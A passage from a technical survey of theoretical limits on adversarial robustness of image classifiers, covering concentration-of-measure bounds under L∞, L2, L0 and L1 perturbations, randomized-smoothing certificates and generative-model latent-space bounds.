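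The cube theorem also gives weaker bounds at these L∞ budgets than at the L2 budgets, which is counterintuitive. On CIFAR-10, it covers at least 89.5% of the cube at the L2 budget of 0.5 but only 53.1% at the L∞ budget, although the L∞ ball is much larger. On ImageNet, it covers all but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube at an L2 radius of 3, but only 51.6% at an L∞ radius of 4/255.

The 99% radius is at most 0.93 in both L2 and L∞. As d grows, this radius becomes a smaller fraction of the cube's L2 diameter, but the L∞ diameter is 1 for every d. A classifier whose boundary depends on only one value needs an L∞ radius of 0.49, which allows every value to change by about half of the range from black to white. A theorem that covers all classifiers therefore cannot show that high dimension helps an L∞ attacker.

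### What is left after the density ceiling

The class-region argument weakens an already modest guarantee. At 8/255, up to 46.9% of the cube may be safe for a class whose region fills half of it, so the safe share of the class is at most 0.469·U_c. If two classes are each spread evenly over half of the cube, U_c is 2 and the theorem implies that at least 6.3% of one class fails. Above U_c = 2.13 the bound is vacuous. At the much larger MNIST budget of 0.3, the bound covers 77.4% of the cube but still becomes vacuous above U_c = 4.4.

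Even raising ε to 1 doesn't solve the problem. An L∞ attacker can then turn any image into any other, but the formula still leaves 0.6% of the cube uncovered and gives no guarantee once U_c exceeds 164.

The theorem guarantees somewhat more for a class with a small region. For a region of volume 0.001, the average among 1,000 classes, a tighter formula from Shafahi and colleagues implies that at least 12.5% of the region lies within 4/255 of another class. If the class fills its region evenly, U_c is 1,000 and at least 12.5% of the class fails. The guarantee disappears when U_c passes about 1,140, so the theorem forces failures only if the class is spread almost perfectly evenly over its region.

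### Normal data with correlated values

Uniform data treat every pixel value as independent of its neighbours, which is far from true of photographs. Prescott and colleagues extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to normal data with any covariance matrix Σ, the table of variances and covariances between values. For every p of at least 2, including L∞, and every set E,

probability of E_ε ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(probability of E) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p),

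where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the square root of Σ can lengthen a vector, measured in Lp.

Their proof first covers independent normal values with variance 1, where the L2 inequality applies directly because an Lp ball with p ≥ 2 contains the L2 ball of the same radius. It then extends the result to other normal data, which are stretched copies of such data, using the norm of Σ^(1/2) to limit how much the stretching can lengthen a step.

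For independent values with variance 1 and p above 2, a half-space whose boundary depends on only one value attains the bound exactly. Suppose an attacker may move each of 784 standard normal values by one standard deviation. Such a half-space then expands from a probability of 50% to only 84.1%, or from 5% to 26%, and these figures are the same for any number of values.

For correlated data, Prescott and colleagues show that the bound is exact under L2, where the worst half-space faces along the direction in which the data vary most. They leave open whether it is exact for other norms. For L∞ it can be far from exact, and a small change to the proof repairs it. Write a data point as Σ^(1/2)·u, with u standard normal, and measure a step in u by its L2 length η. Row i of Σ^(1/2) has L2 length σ_i, the standard deviation of value i, so the step moves value i by at most σ_i·η. A step of L2 length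 ε/σ_max in u therefore has an L∞ size of at most ε in the data, where σ_max is the largest of the standard deviations. The L2 inequality for u then gives

probability of E_ε ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(probability of E) + ε/σ_max) under L∞.

A half-space that thresholds the coordinate with the largest variance attains this bound, so the worst boundary for L∞ depends on a single coordinate for every normal distribution. The bound does not depend on the dimension d or on the correlations between coordinates.

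The table shows how differently correlation affects the two norms. It gives the smallest possible expansion of a set that starts at 50% probability, for normal data with d = 3,072, a standard deviation of 0.25 for each value, and the CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Data | L∞ at 8/255 | L2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every two values | 55.0% | 52.0% |

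When pixel values are correlated, overall brightness varies so much that most images are far in L2 from a boundary between dark and bright images. The L2 bound becomes much weaker, while the L∞ bound does not change. The L2 bound is strong only for data that vary little in every direction, and the L∞ bound is weak even for those data.

By the same formula, an error set with probability 5% in this example need only expand to 6.4% at 8/255. Real pixel values are not normally distributed, so this figure indicates the rough size of the effect but is not a bound for CIFAR-10. This result gave Prescott and colleagues a reason to look for slow-growing half-spaces in samples of real images.

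### Whether the sphere gives a stronger L∞ guarantee

Shafahi and colleagues remark that L∞ guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. This is right in raw numbers, since the 99% distances at d = 3,072 carry over from L2 to L∞, and they are 0.052 on the unit sphere and 0.93 on the cube.

But the coordinates are much smaller on the sphere. A typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072 = 0.018, and a radius of 0.052 is 2.9 times that. On the cube, a typical coordinate is 0.29 from the centre, and a radius of 0.93 is 3.2 times that. Relative to the size of the coordinates, the two guarantees are nearly the same.

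The hardest half of the sphere is again a hemisphere, such as the one where the first coordinate is negative. To reach it from a point whose first coordinate is t > 0, an attacker has to lower that coordinate by t and rescale the others very slightly to stay on the sphere, so the L∞ distance is almost exactly t. Covering 99% of the sphere therefore takes about 2.33/√d in L∞, as in L2.

A budget of 8/255 on the cube is 0.109 standard deviations of a pixel value. The same relative budget on the sphere is about 0.002. It expands a half-sphere from 50% to 54.3% of the sphere, while the 8/255 budget expands a half-cube, split on one pixel value, from 50% to 53.1% of the cube. The sphere's apparent advantage comes almost entirely from the choice of units.

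### Random boundaries and linear classifiers

Unlike the worst boundary for L∞, a boundary in a random direction does not depend on a single value. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) studies the ratio of the L2 distance to the L∞ distance from a point to a randomly chosen flat boundary. The aim is to estimate the volume of a thin layer around a network's decision boundary using an L∞ attack that needs little compute, but the volume formula requires Euclidean distances. The paper proves that the ratio concentrates around a mean that approaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in high dimension.

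A ratio below 1 is impossible, because the L2 size of a change is never smaller than its L∞ size. The proof drops a factor of √d by treating a vector whose entries are all 1/√d as if it had L∞ length 1. By the dual-norm rule, the correct ratio is ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 for a random w. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defending image encoders against backdoors, restates the result from probability theory that a standard normal vector has an L1 length near √(2/π)·d and an L2 length near √d. The ratio is therefore about 0.80·√d, or 44 on CIFAR-10 and 310 on ImageNet.

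With this correction, the variance bound of Burfitt and colleagues limits the standard deviation around these means to about 1.1. Their practical conclusion still holds, since the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor when d is fixed. It is less certain that this factor applies to trained networks. They cite evidence that network boundaries are nearly flat close to the data, but training determines the direction of a boundary, which may not resemble a random one.

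For random boundaries, an L∞ budget of 8/255 acts like an L2 budget of 1.39. On uniform data this shifts the boundary by 4.8 standard deviations, leaving fewer than one point in a million out of reach. At the same budget, the theorem for all classifiers guarantees only that 53.1% of points are within reach. The guarantee is weaker because the L∞ ball gets nearly all of its extra reach in typical directions, but the theorem must also hold for exceptional ones.

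Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out how the attack budget must scale with the input dimension d for attacks on a linear classifier to be neither negligible nor always successful. Their inputs have independent normal entries with variance 1/d, so an input has length about 1. An Lq attack of size ε shifts the classifier's score by up to ε times the dual norm of the weights. For weights of ordinary size spread over all the entries, that norm grows as d^(1/q*), where q* is the dual index. The budget must therefore shrink as d^(−1/q*), which is 1/√d for L2 and 1/d for L∞.

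These rates need converting because pixel values do not shrink as an image gains pixels. Multiplying all lengths by √d makes the L2 budget constant and the L∞ budget proportional to 1/√d. The budgets scale the same way for a boundary in the cube defined by the average of all values. An L∞ attacker can reach that boundary from 99% of the cube with a budget of 2.33/√(12d), which is about 6/255 at MNIST's dimension, 3/255 at CIFAR-10's and 0.4/255 at ImageNet's.

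Classifiers that use all the input values become more vulnerable to L∞ perturbations as the dimension d grows, with the radius needed to fool them shrinking as 1/√d, even though the radius in the theorem for all classifiers stays fixed. Vilucchio and colleagues note that sparse classifiers, which put their weight on few values, can behave differently.

They also report that L2 attacks cause more errors than L∞ attacks at equal rescaled budgets. The rescaling explains this. With a rescaled budget of s, the L2 ball has radius s/√d and the L∞ ball has radius s/d, so the L∞ ball fits inside the L2 ball, with its corners touching the surface. Every L∞ attack is therefore also an allowed L2 attack. In their formulas, the L∞ attack shifts the score by √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times as much as the L2 attack, the same constant as for random boundaries.

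Benchmarks use unequal rescaled budgets, which changes the order. Against a linear classifier with such spread-out weights, the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is as strong as an L2 budget of 1.39, which is 2.8 times the benchmark L2 budget. On ImageNet, it is as strong as an L2 budget of 4.9, which is 1.6 times the benchmark L2 budget.

Most of the paper concerns consistent attacks, which leave the true label unchanged. Suppose the true rule is also linear. A consistent perturbation must then be orthogonal to the true weights, so that the true score does not change, and only the component of the classifier's weights orthogonal to the true weights helps the attacker. If the two weight vectors have the same length and correlation m, an L2 attack keeps a fraction √(1 − m²) of its strength, which is 87% at m = 0.5 and 44% at m = 0.9. For a fixed budget in the paper's units, the probability that a consistent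 attack exists still tends to 1 as d grows, unless the classifier matches the true rule perfectly or has suitably sparse weights.

Their analysis suggests defending a classifier by penalising the dual norm of its weights during training. For L∞ attacks the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and penalising it is well known to produce sparse classifiers. The penalty therefore favours boundaries that depend on few input values, and the L∞ theorem is weak for such boundaries. A sparse classifier may be less accurate, and for photographs it almost certainly would be.

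### Why certificates from noise shrink in L∞

Dimension also limits L∞ guarantees of the opposite kind, which prove that a classifier is safe at a given input. Randomized smoothing is the best-known method for images. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, gives the standard radius for normal noise with standard deviation σ:

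r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 size below r can change the answer.

The guarantee rests on the same geometry as the impossibility theorems. Among all sets of noisy inputs with probability p, a half-space loses probability fastest when the input moves, and moving the input an L2 distance s lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most s/σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which lets the noise level vary between regions of the input space, states this as the lemma that σ·Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the L2 distance moved.

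An L∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an L2 ball with the same center exactly when the L2 radius is at least ε√d. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore gives an L∞ certificate of radius r/√d (see the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, 2023). With noise level σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 99% and a runner-up probability of 1%, r is 1.16. This certifies an L∞ radius of 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8/255 on ImageNet.

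More noise would raise the radius, but it also destroys the image. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) calculates that 100,000 noisy copies can certify an L2 radius of at most about 4σ. To cover the usual L∞ budgets, σ must then be at least 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the noise added to every pixel value would therefore have a standard deviation of at least one and a half times the full range from black to white.

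For Gaussian noise, converting an L2 certificate to L∞ loses nothing. The certificate must hold for every base classifier that gives the observed probability, including one whose boundary depends on the average of all input values. Changing every value by ε can move the input straight towards that boundary by an L2 distance of ε√d. The certificate is therefore limited by the boundary that is easiest to attack, whereas the impossibility theorem is limited by the one that is hardest to attack. The L∞ distances to these two boundaries differ by a factor of √d, so neither kind of result applies over a wide range of perturbation budgets.

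Several groups asked in 2020 whether another kind of noise could avoid the loss. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise with independent values, the largest certifiable Lp radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) when p is above 2. For L∞ this rate is 1/√d, the same as for normal noise. With uniform noise inside an L1 or L∞ ball, the L∞ radius falls faster, as 1/d.

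In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. They showed that any noise that certifies an L∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a variance of order at least d·ε² in 99% of the values, with a constant that depends on the gap between the top two classes. The noise in those values must therefore grow at least as fast as ε√d, and they conclude that it eventually overwhelms the information in the image.

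*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) attributes the limit to how little information about the base classifier the certificate uses. If the certificate uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise, no noise distribution can give useful accuracy at an L∞ radius of order 1/√d, or at a fixed L2 radius, once d is large enough. A certificate that uses more information about the classifier can avoid this limit.

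The 2023 survey describes a later method, double-sampling randomized smoothing, which also measures the top-class probability under a second, truncated noise distribution. For suitable base classifiers, its L2 radius can grow as √d, which would convert to an L∞ radius that stays constant as d grows. This rate doesn't show that current networks reach an L∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet.

Some later papers state the dimension problem for L2 as well. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the result that the L2 radius for symmetric noise is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For normal noise, the ball's radius grows as σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in every dimension, consistent with the practical cap of 4σ. The L∞ radius does shrink with dimension at a fixed noise level.

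Converting an L2 radius to an L∞ radius shrinks it even for inputs much smaller than images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies only against changes to the network traffic features that an attacker can control, roughly 15 to 25 judging by the conversion factor. An L2 radius of 0.05 then covers L∞ changes of only 0.010 to 0.013, well below the paper's smallest L∞ budget of 0.05.

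## L0 bounds on the number of changed pixels

The proof behind the L2 and L∞ bounds gives no useful L0 bound. It works because the map from normal points to the cube shortens distances, but a short step between two normal points usually changes every coordinate a little, and so does the matching step in the cube. That step is small in L2, but its L0 size is d, the largest possible.

The proof weakens gradually as p falls towards 0. For p below 2, it shows that the ε-expansion of a half-cube fills at least Φ(√(2π)·ε·d^(1/2−1/p)) of the cube. The factor in front of ε is 1/√d at p = 1 and d^(−3/2) at p = ½, and it vanishes as p approaches 0. Shafahi and colleagues therefore switch to a method of the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which counts changes and ignores lengths. For any set A in the cube, with A_k the set of points that at most k changed values can bring into A,

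volume of A_k ≥ 1 − exp(−k²/d)/(volume of A).

### An induction over the values

Let N(x) be the smallest number of values that an attacker must change to bring x into A, and let v be the volume of A. The proof bounds the average of exp(t·N(x)) over the cube, for a positive number t that stays free until the end. This average gives heavy weight to points that are many changes away from A, so a bound on it limits how many such points exist. The claim is that

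average of exp(t·N(x)) ≤ exp(d·t²/4)/v.

With only one value, N is 0 on A and 1 everywhere else, so the average is v + (1 − v)·e^t. Talagrand's inequality keeps this below exp(t²/4)/v. In general form, it applies to any function g with values between 0 and 1:

(average of the smaller of e^t and 1/g) × (average of g) ≤ exp(t²/4).

Now suppose the claim holds for d − 1 values, and fix the first value of x at ω. The attacker can keep ω and change the other values until they lie in the slice A_ω, the set of all settings of the other values that form a point of A with ω. Alternatively, the attacker can use one change to replace ω. The other values then only need to reach the larger set B of settings that form a point of A with at least one choice of the first value.

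Both routes are problems with d − 1 values, so the claim already applies to them. The first bounds the average by exp((d−1)t²/4)/vol(A_ω), and the second bounds it by e^t·exp((d−1)t²/4)/vol(B). The true average is at most the smaller of these bounds. With g(ω) = vol(A_ω)/vol(B), averaging over ω and applying Talagrand's inequality adds a factor of exp(t²/4). The average of g is v/vol(B), so vol(B) cancels and the claim holds for d values.

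By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average M exceeds a level L on at most a fraction M/L of the points. Every point x outside A_k has N(x) > k, so exp(t·N(x)) > exp(t·k). Since the average of exp(t·N(x)) is at most exp(d·t²/4)/v, the fraction of points outside A_k is at most exp(d·t²/4 − t·k)/v. This bound is smallest at t = 2k/d, where it equals exp(−k²/d)/v.

The √d comes from the induction, in which each value adds only t²/4 to the exponent, just as the variances of independent errors add. The number of changes needed to reach A from a typical point therefore grows as √d.

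### From values to pixels

For a class region that fills at most half of the cube, the complement has volume at least ½. The class-region argument then gives

share of class c that is safe from k changes ≤ 2·U_c·exp(−k²/d).

For uniform data, where U_c is 1, the right-hand side falls to 1% at k = 2.30√d, or about 128 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 893 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image. The number of changed values grows as √d, so the fraction of the image they make up falls as 1/√d.

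Shafahi and colleagues call every coordinate a pixel, but the inequality can also count whole colour pixels, as most sparse attacks do. Mahloujifar and colleagues state it for any product distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each can have its own distribution over any set. A coordinate can therefore be a whole pixel, with its colour as a point in a three-dimensional cube. A CIFAR-10 image then has 1,024 coordinates and an ImageNet image has 50,176.

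| Images | Coordinates | Number of coordinates | Changes needed for 99% | Share changed | Fewest changes with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 784 | 65 | 8.3% | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | values | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole pixels | 1,024 | 74 | 7.2% | 27 |
| ImageNet | values | 150,528 | 893 | 0.59% | 324 |
| ImageNet | whole pixels | 50,176 | 516 | 1.0% | 187 |

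An attacker who can change every value in a pixel needs to change 74 pixels on CIFAR-10. Counting changed values instead gives 128, which could mean up to 128 pixels, because each value could lie in a different pixel.

The product version also removes a weakness of the L2 bound. In the earlier example, images were spread evenly over a box of side 0.9, and their density ceiling relative to the full cube was enormous. With that ceiling, the L0 bound gives no guarantee on CIFAR-10 until the attacker can change about 576 of the 1,024 pixels. But uniform data in the box also follow a product distribution, and narrowing the range of each value does not affect how many values an attacker must change. Using the box as the reference therefore brings the 99% figure back to 74 pixels.

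A product distribution cannot capture the dependence between pixels. Suppose every image is a single shade of grey, and a classifier errs exactly on the images darker than mid-grey. An attacker must then change every pixel of a light image to reach an error, so the data are not concentrated at all under L0. Photographs fall between this case and independent pixels.

For independent pixels, the inequality also applies to the error set without the doubling step, because it includes the volume of A directly. At an error rate of 12.5%, about the average for the robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's L∞ collection, the set of images within 83 pixels of an error has probability at least 99%.

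### The slack in the inequality

The last column of the table matters most in practice. The formula gives no guarantee when k is below √(d·ln 2) = 0.83√d, even for uniform data. Every sparse budget listed earlier is below this threshold. The largest budgets are 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 27, and 100 pixels on ImageNet, where it is 187.

A simple classifier shows that the formula is loose. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) studies a classifier that labels an image dark if its values sum to less than d/2 and light otherwise. For uniform data at CIFAR-10's dimension, the sum has a standard deviation of 16, so 99% of images exceed the threshold by less than 37.2. Setting a bright value to zero lowers the sum by almost 1, so changing about 38 values is enough, while the formula gives 128. If the attacker can change whole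 pixels, changing about 14 of the brightest is enough, while the formula gives 74.

A boundary based on the number of bright pixels is harder to cross than one based on the pixel sum. A pixel counts as bright if its three values add up to more than 1.5. Repainting a pixel changes the count by at most one, however bright the pixel was. The count has a standard deviation of √1,024/2 = 16, so changing about 37 pixels is enough to reach the boundary from 99% of images. On ImageNet it takes about 260.

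For large d, no half of the cube is harder to reach than this one. Dai and Gifford quote an isoperimetric theorem of Harper's for coordinates that can take many values (Diochnos and colleagues relied on Harper's theorem for strings of bits). Among all sets of a given size, the slowest-growing ones limit how many coordinates fall in some chosen part of their range. With a normal approximation, a set that fills half of the cube has

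volume of A_k ≥ about Φ(2k/√d),

and the bright-pixel boundary attains this. The 99% radius is thus 1.16√d, half of what Talagrand's form gives. The table applies this to the sparse budgets, with whole pixels as coordinates.

| Dataset | Budget in pixels | Talagrand's form | Share of the cube within reach, by Harper's theorem | Density ceiling at which the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | vacuous | 62% | 2.7 |
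| CIFAR-10 | 10 | vacuous | 73% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | vacuous | 89% | 9.5 |
| ImageNet | 20 | vacuous | 57% | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 50 | vacuous | 67% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 100 | vacuous | 81% | 5.4 |

So the budgets in the table are large enough for an L0 guarantee when classes are spread out. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U_c is 2, and any classifier can be made to misclassify at least 79% of one class by changing at most 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. But a density ceiling of 10 already removes the guarantee at every budget in the table, and image classes are far more concentrated than that. A sharper inequality helps only a little. For large U_c, Harper's theorem lowers the required number of changes by a factor of √2, from about √(d·ln U_c) under Talagrand's form to about √(d·ln U_c/2).

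Shafahi and colleagues also derive a sharper bound by tuning a second constant in the induction. For a half-cube, the volume out of reach of k pixel changes is at most exp(−2(k − 0.59√d)²/d). For large k this decays at the same rate as the bound from Harper's theorem, but on CIFAR-10 it takes effect only above 19 pixels. At 20 pixels it guarantees only that 0.3% of the cube is within reach, although the half-cube itself already fills half. They use the bound to show when a class must contain at least one vulnerable image. At 74 pixels on CIFAR-10, this holds for any class that occupies more than about 0.26% of the cube.

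### A bound over all possible images

Density ceilings are needed because a data distribution can favour some images over others. Dai and Gifford avoid them by counting every possible image equally. Digital images have finitely many possible values per channel, so there are finitely many images of a given size. Dai and Gifford treat each image as a vertex of a graph and connect two images if they differ in exactly one channel value. The L0 distance between two images is then the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

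A class is "interesting" if the classifier assigns it at least one image and at most half of all images. By the theorem, the fraction of images in an interesting class that keep their label under every change of up to c√d + 2 values is less than 2·exp(−2c²). The proof is by contradiction. If the fraction were at least that large, every image within c√d + 2 changed values of the images that keep their label would also be in the class. But by Harper's theorem, there are more such images than the class contains.

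Setting the share to 1% gives c = 1.63. The proof also works with whole pixels as coordinates. In that case, repainting at most 54 pixels per image is enough to change the label of 99% of the images in the class if they are CIFAR-10-sized, and at most 366 if they are ImageNet-sized.

These numbers do not depend on the size of the class, which is the main gain over the formula with U_c. For a class spread evenly over a region with a volume of 0.001, U_c is 1,000. To guarantee that 99% of this class fails on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues' formula requires changing 112 pixels. Dai and Gifford's bound requires 54, because small sets have proportionally more of their points near the edge.

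The theorem describes the images a classifier puts into a class, most of which look like noise, rather than the photographs that belong there. Photographs are such a tiny share of all possible images that every one of them could be among the safe 1%.

Dai and Gifford use the pixel-sum classifier to show that the √d rate cannot be improved. For any c, at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the dark images keep their label under every change of up to c√d − 2 values. With c = 1/8, at least half of the dark images of ImageNet size keep their label when any 46 values change. Therefore, no theorem that covers every classifier can guarantee failures after, say, log d changes.

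Their theorem also covers the other norms. A changed value moves by at most 1, so k changes have an L2 size of at most √k, and the L0 bound of order √d becomes an L2 bound of order d^(1/4). This bound grows with d, unlike the constant L2 radius found earlier, because of rounding. If values can only be 0 or 1, every change has size 1, so an attacker cannot spread a small L2 budget over many values. For finer rounding, with b bits per value, they prove a second L2 bound of 3.26 + 2√d/2^b for 99% of an interesting class. At the usual 8 bits, this is 3.7 for CIFAR-10 and 6.3 for ImageNet, and it stays below the first bound until images have hundreds of millions of values.

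### Human vision as a classifier

Since the theorem makes no assumption about how a classifier works, Dai and Gifford apply it to people. They imagine a person who sees an image on a monitor and either picks a label or declines to label it. Each answer is stored so that the same image always gets the same response, which makes the procedure a classifier. If the person declines to label random static, the unlabelled images make up more than half of all images, and the labelled ones together form an interesting class. Most labelled images are then about √d changes away from an unlabelled one.

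They connect this to line drawings. A few thin strokes change a small share of the pixels but can add a recognisable object, such as the parachute in their illustration, to a photograph or to random static. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human perception should not be robust to every small perturbation, because people are not.

The conclusion is reasonable for strokes that a person can see, but the theorem supports it only weakly. "Most labelled images" again counts every image equally. Presumably nearly all of these images are static in which a viewer can just make out something, so it is no surprise that a few changes erase it. The theorem shows that robustness to every √d-sized change over the whole image space is impossible, even for human vision, but it does not show that repainting 54 pixels can make an ordinary photograph unrecognisable.

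### The √d threshold in a two-class model

The bounds so far are upper limits on robustness. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) show in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that, in a simple model of noisy data, a classifier can also withstand almost as many changes as an attacker needs to destroy all information about the label. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In their main example, each of the d input values is y/√d plus independent standard normal noise, so each value is only weakly related to the label. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses the sign of the sum of all the values and errs on 15.9% of inputs.

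An attacker can defeat this classifier by changing a single input value. Input values in the model are unbounded, so the attacker can make one large enough to outweigh all the others. The same is true of every linear classifier in this model. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which is why defeating the pixel-sum classifier takes about √d changes.

Discarding the k largest and the k smallest terms before adding up the rest limits how far k changed pixels can shift the sum. This removes any extreme values an attacker plants. A less extreme value can survive, but it shifts the sum by no more than an ordinary large value would, and the largest of d normal values is only about √(2·ln d). The k changes together shift the sum by an amount of order k·√(ln d), while its natural spread is √d. The attack therefore has a negligible effect as long as k grows more slowly than √(d/ln d).

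In the other direction, Delgosha and colleagues construct an attack that removes all information about the label. The attacker keeps every value that is more likely under the wrong label. The attacker keeps each value that is more likely under the right label with probability equal to the ratio of its density under the wrong label to its density under the right one, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The values then have the same distribution under both labels, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

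The two distributions of a single value differ only slightly, and the attack changes each value with a probability of about 0.80/√d. It therefore makes about 0.80√d changes on average, or 44 at CIFAR-10's dimension and 310 at ImageNet's. The paper allows a budget of √d·ln d so that the attack almost never needs more changes than it is allowed.

The threshold is asymptotic, and the guarantee for the classifier is very weak at the size of real images. With d = 150,528, the paper's error bound is better than guessing only for one or two changed values. The bound's constants are probably far from the best possible, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform.

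*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the result from normal noise to any smooth noise distribution that meets some technical conditions. The classifier converts each value into a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the value favours one label, and then trims and adds as before. If k grows as d^α with α below ½, its error under attack approaches the lowest error possible without an attacker. If α is above ½, every classifier's error approaches 50%. The theorem does not cover the case where k is a fixed multiple of √d.

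This sharp threshold depends on the label's signal being spread evenly over the values. One example in the 2021 paper gives the first value a stronger signal, d^(−1/3) instead of about d^(−1/2). A classifier that ignores this value can withstand nearly √d changes, but one that uses it can withstand only about d^(1/3), because changing the most informative value helps the attacker most. In other mixtures, the best achievable error rises gradually with the number of allowed changes, because the classifier has to ignore more and more of the informative values. If the signal is split equally among only m values, the threshold falls to about √m, up to logarithmic factors.

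### The boundary on one pixel

The same dependence on m holds in the cube, and it reverses the L∞ ranking of boundaries by how hard they are to reach. The boundary at x_1 = ½ is the hardest to reach under L∞ but the easiest under L0, because changing one value is always enough.

For a boundary on the average of m values, the 99% radius is about 0.67/√m in L∞ and about 0.67√m in L0, once m is fairly large. With m = 100, an L∞ attacker must change each value by 0.067, or 17/255, and an L0 attacker must change 7 values. With m = 3,072, the L∞ attacker needs 3/255 and the L0 attacker needs 38 values. The product of the two radii stays near 0.45 for any such m, so changing m to increase one radius reduces the other by about the same factor.

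L1 behaves much like L0, because changing k values moves a point by an L1 distance of at most k. The general cube theorem gives an L1 radius of 0.93√d, and a set whose boundary is a threshold on the average of all values requires 0.67√d. The table compares the four norms for uniform data and a set that fills half of the cube. The relative radius is the proven radius divided by the largest distance between two points of the cube, and the figures in brackets are for d = 3,072.

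| Norm | Proven radius for 99% | Relative radius | Most robust known boundary | Its 99% radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Talagrand's form | 2.30√d (128) | 2.30/√d (4.2%) | number of bright values | 1.16√d (64) |
| L1 | 0.93√d (51) | 0.93/√d (1.7%) | average of all values | 0.67√d (37) |
| L2 | 0.93 | 0.93/√d (1.7%) | average of all values | 0.67 |
| L∞ | 0.93 | 0.93 (93%) | one value | 0.49 |

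Defending a classifier against L∞ attacks can make it more vulnerable to L0 attacks. The weight penalty that protects a linear classifier against L∞ attacks also favours sparse weights, so an attacker with an L0 budget needs to change fewer values to alter the prediction.

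## Bounds that pass through a generative model's latent space

The bounds so far compare images with points spread evenly through the cube, so a class that fills little of the cube gets little or no guarantee. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids that comparison by assuming that a generative model produces the images. The model draws a latent vector z of independent standard normal values, and a neural network g turns it into an image g(z). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to the latent vectors, and the smoothness of g turns a bound on distances between latent vectors into a bound on distances between images.

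### The theorem

The latent dimension d_z is the number of values in z, and it is usually far below the input dimension d. Fawzi and colleagues used d_z = 100 for small colour images. The generator has smoothness constant L if moving z by a Euclidean distance r moves the image by at most L·r in the norm used to measure the perturbation.

Fix a class c, and let Φ(a_c) be the probability that the classifier gives a generated image some other label. By the Gaussian inequality, the latent vectors within r of those other labels have probability at least Φ(a_c + r). Subtracting the ones that already have another label leaves at least Φ(a_c + r) − Φ(a_c), and these vectors belong to class c but lie within r of a different label. A latent step of ε/L moves the image by at most ε. Adding up the classes gives

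share of images within ε of a different label ≥ Σ_c [Φ(a_c + ε/L) − Φ(a_c)].

The bound does not depend on the density ceiling U_c, so it still works when the generated images form a thin surface inside the cube. Like the class-region argument, it does not require the classifier to make any errors. The table gives the latent distance r that the formula requires for classes of equal size.

| Share of images within reach | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
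|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 1.81 | 1.17 |

If no class has more than half of the images, a simpler bound is 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−r²/2), which gives 83% at r = 2. Fawzi and colleagues also show that two classifiers that disagree on a small share of images must have perturbations in common. The share of images on which a single perturbation fools both is at least this bound minus twice the rate of disagreement.

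With two equal classes, a classifier whose boundary is flat in latent space attains the bound if g stretches every distance by exactly L. Most other boundaries are less robust. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard of unit cells in latent space, with neighbouring cells in different classes. In 100 dimensions, at least 99.4% of points in the checkerboard are within 0.05 of another class, compared with 4% when the boundary is flat.

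### The latent dimension and the pixel count

Suppose a generator with latent dimension d_z = 100 and Lipschitz constant L = 2 in the L2 norm produces CIFAR-10-sized images. For any classifier that assigns the ten labels equally often, at least half of the images lie within 0.73 of an image with a different label, and at least 99% lie within 3.6. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, a perturbation can change the label of at least 37% of images.

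The latent dimension d_z does not appear in that calculation, but it matters when the distance is measured relative to the length of an image. A latent vector has length close to √d_z, which is 10 here. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images to the same typical length, so the relative distance is r·L′/√d_z, where L′ is the smoothness constant after rescaling. If L′ stays fixed, quadrupling d_z halves the relative distance.

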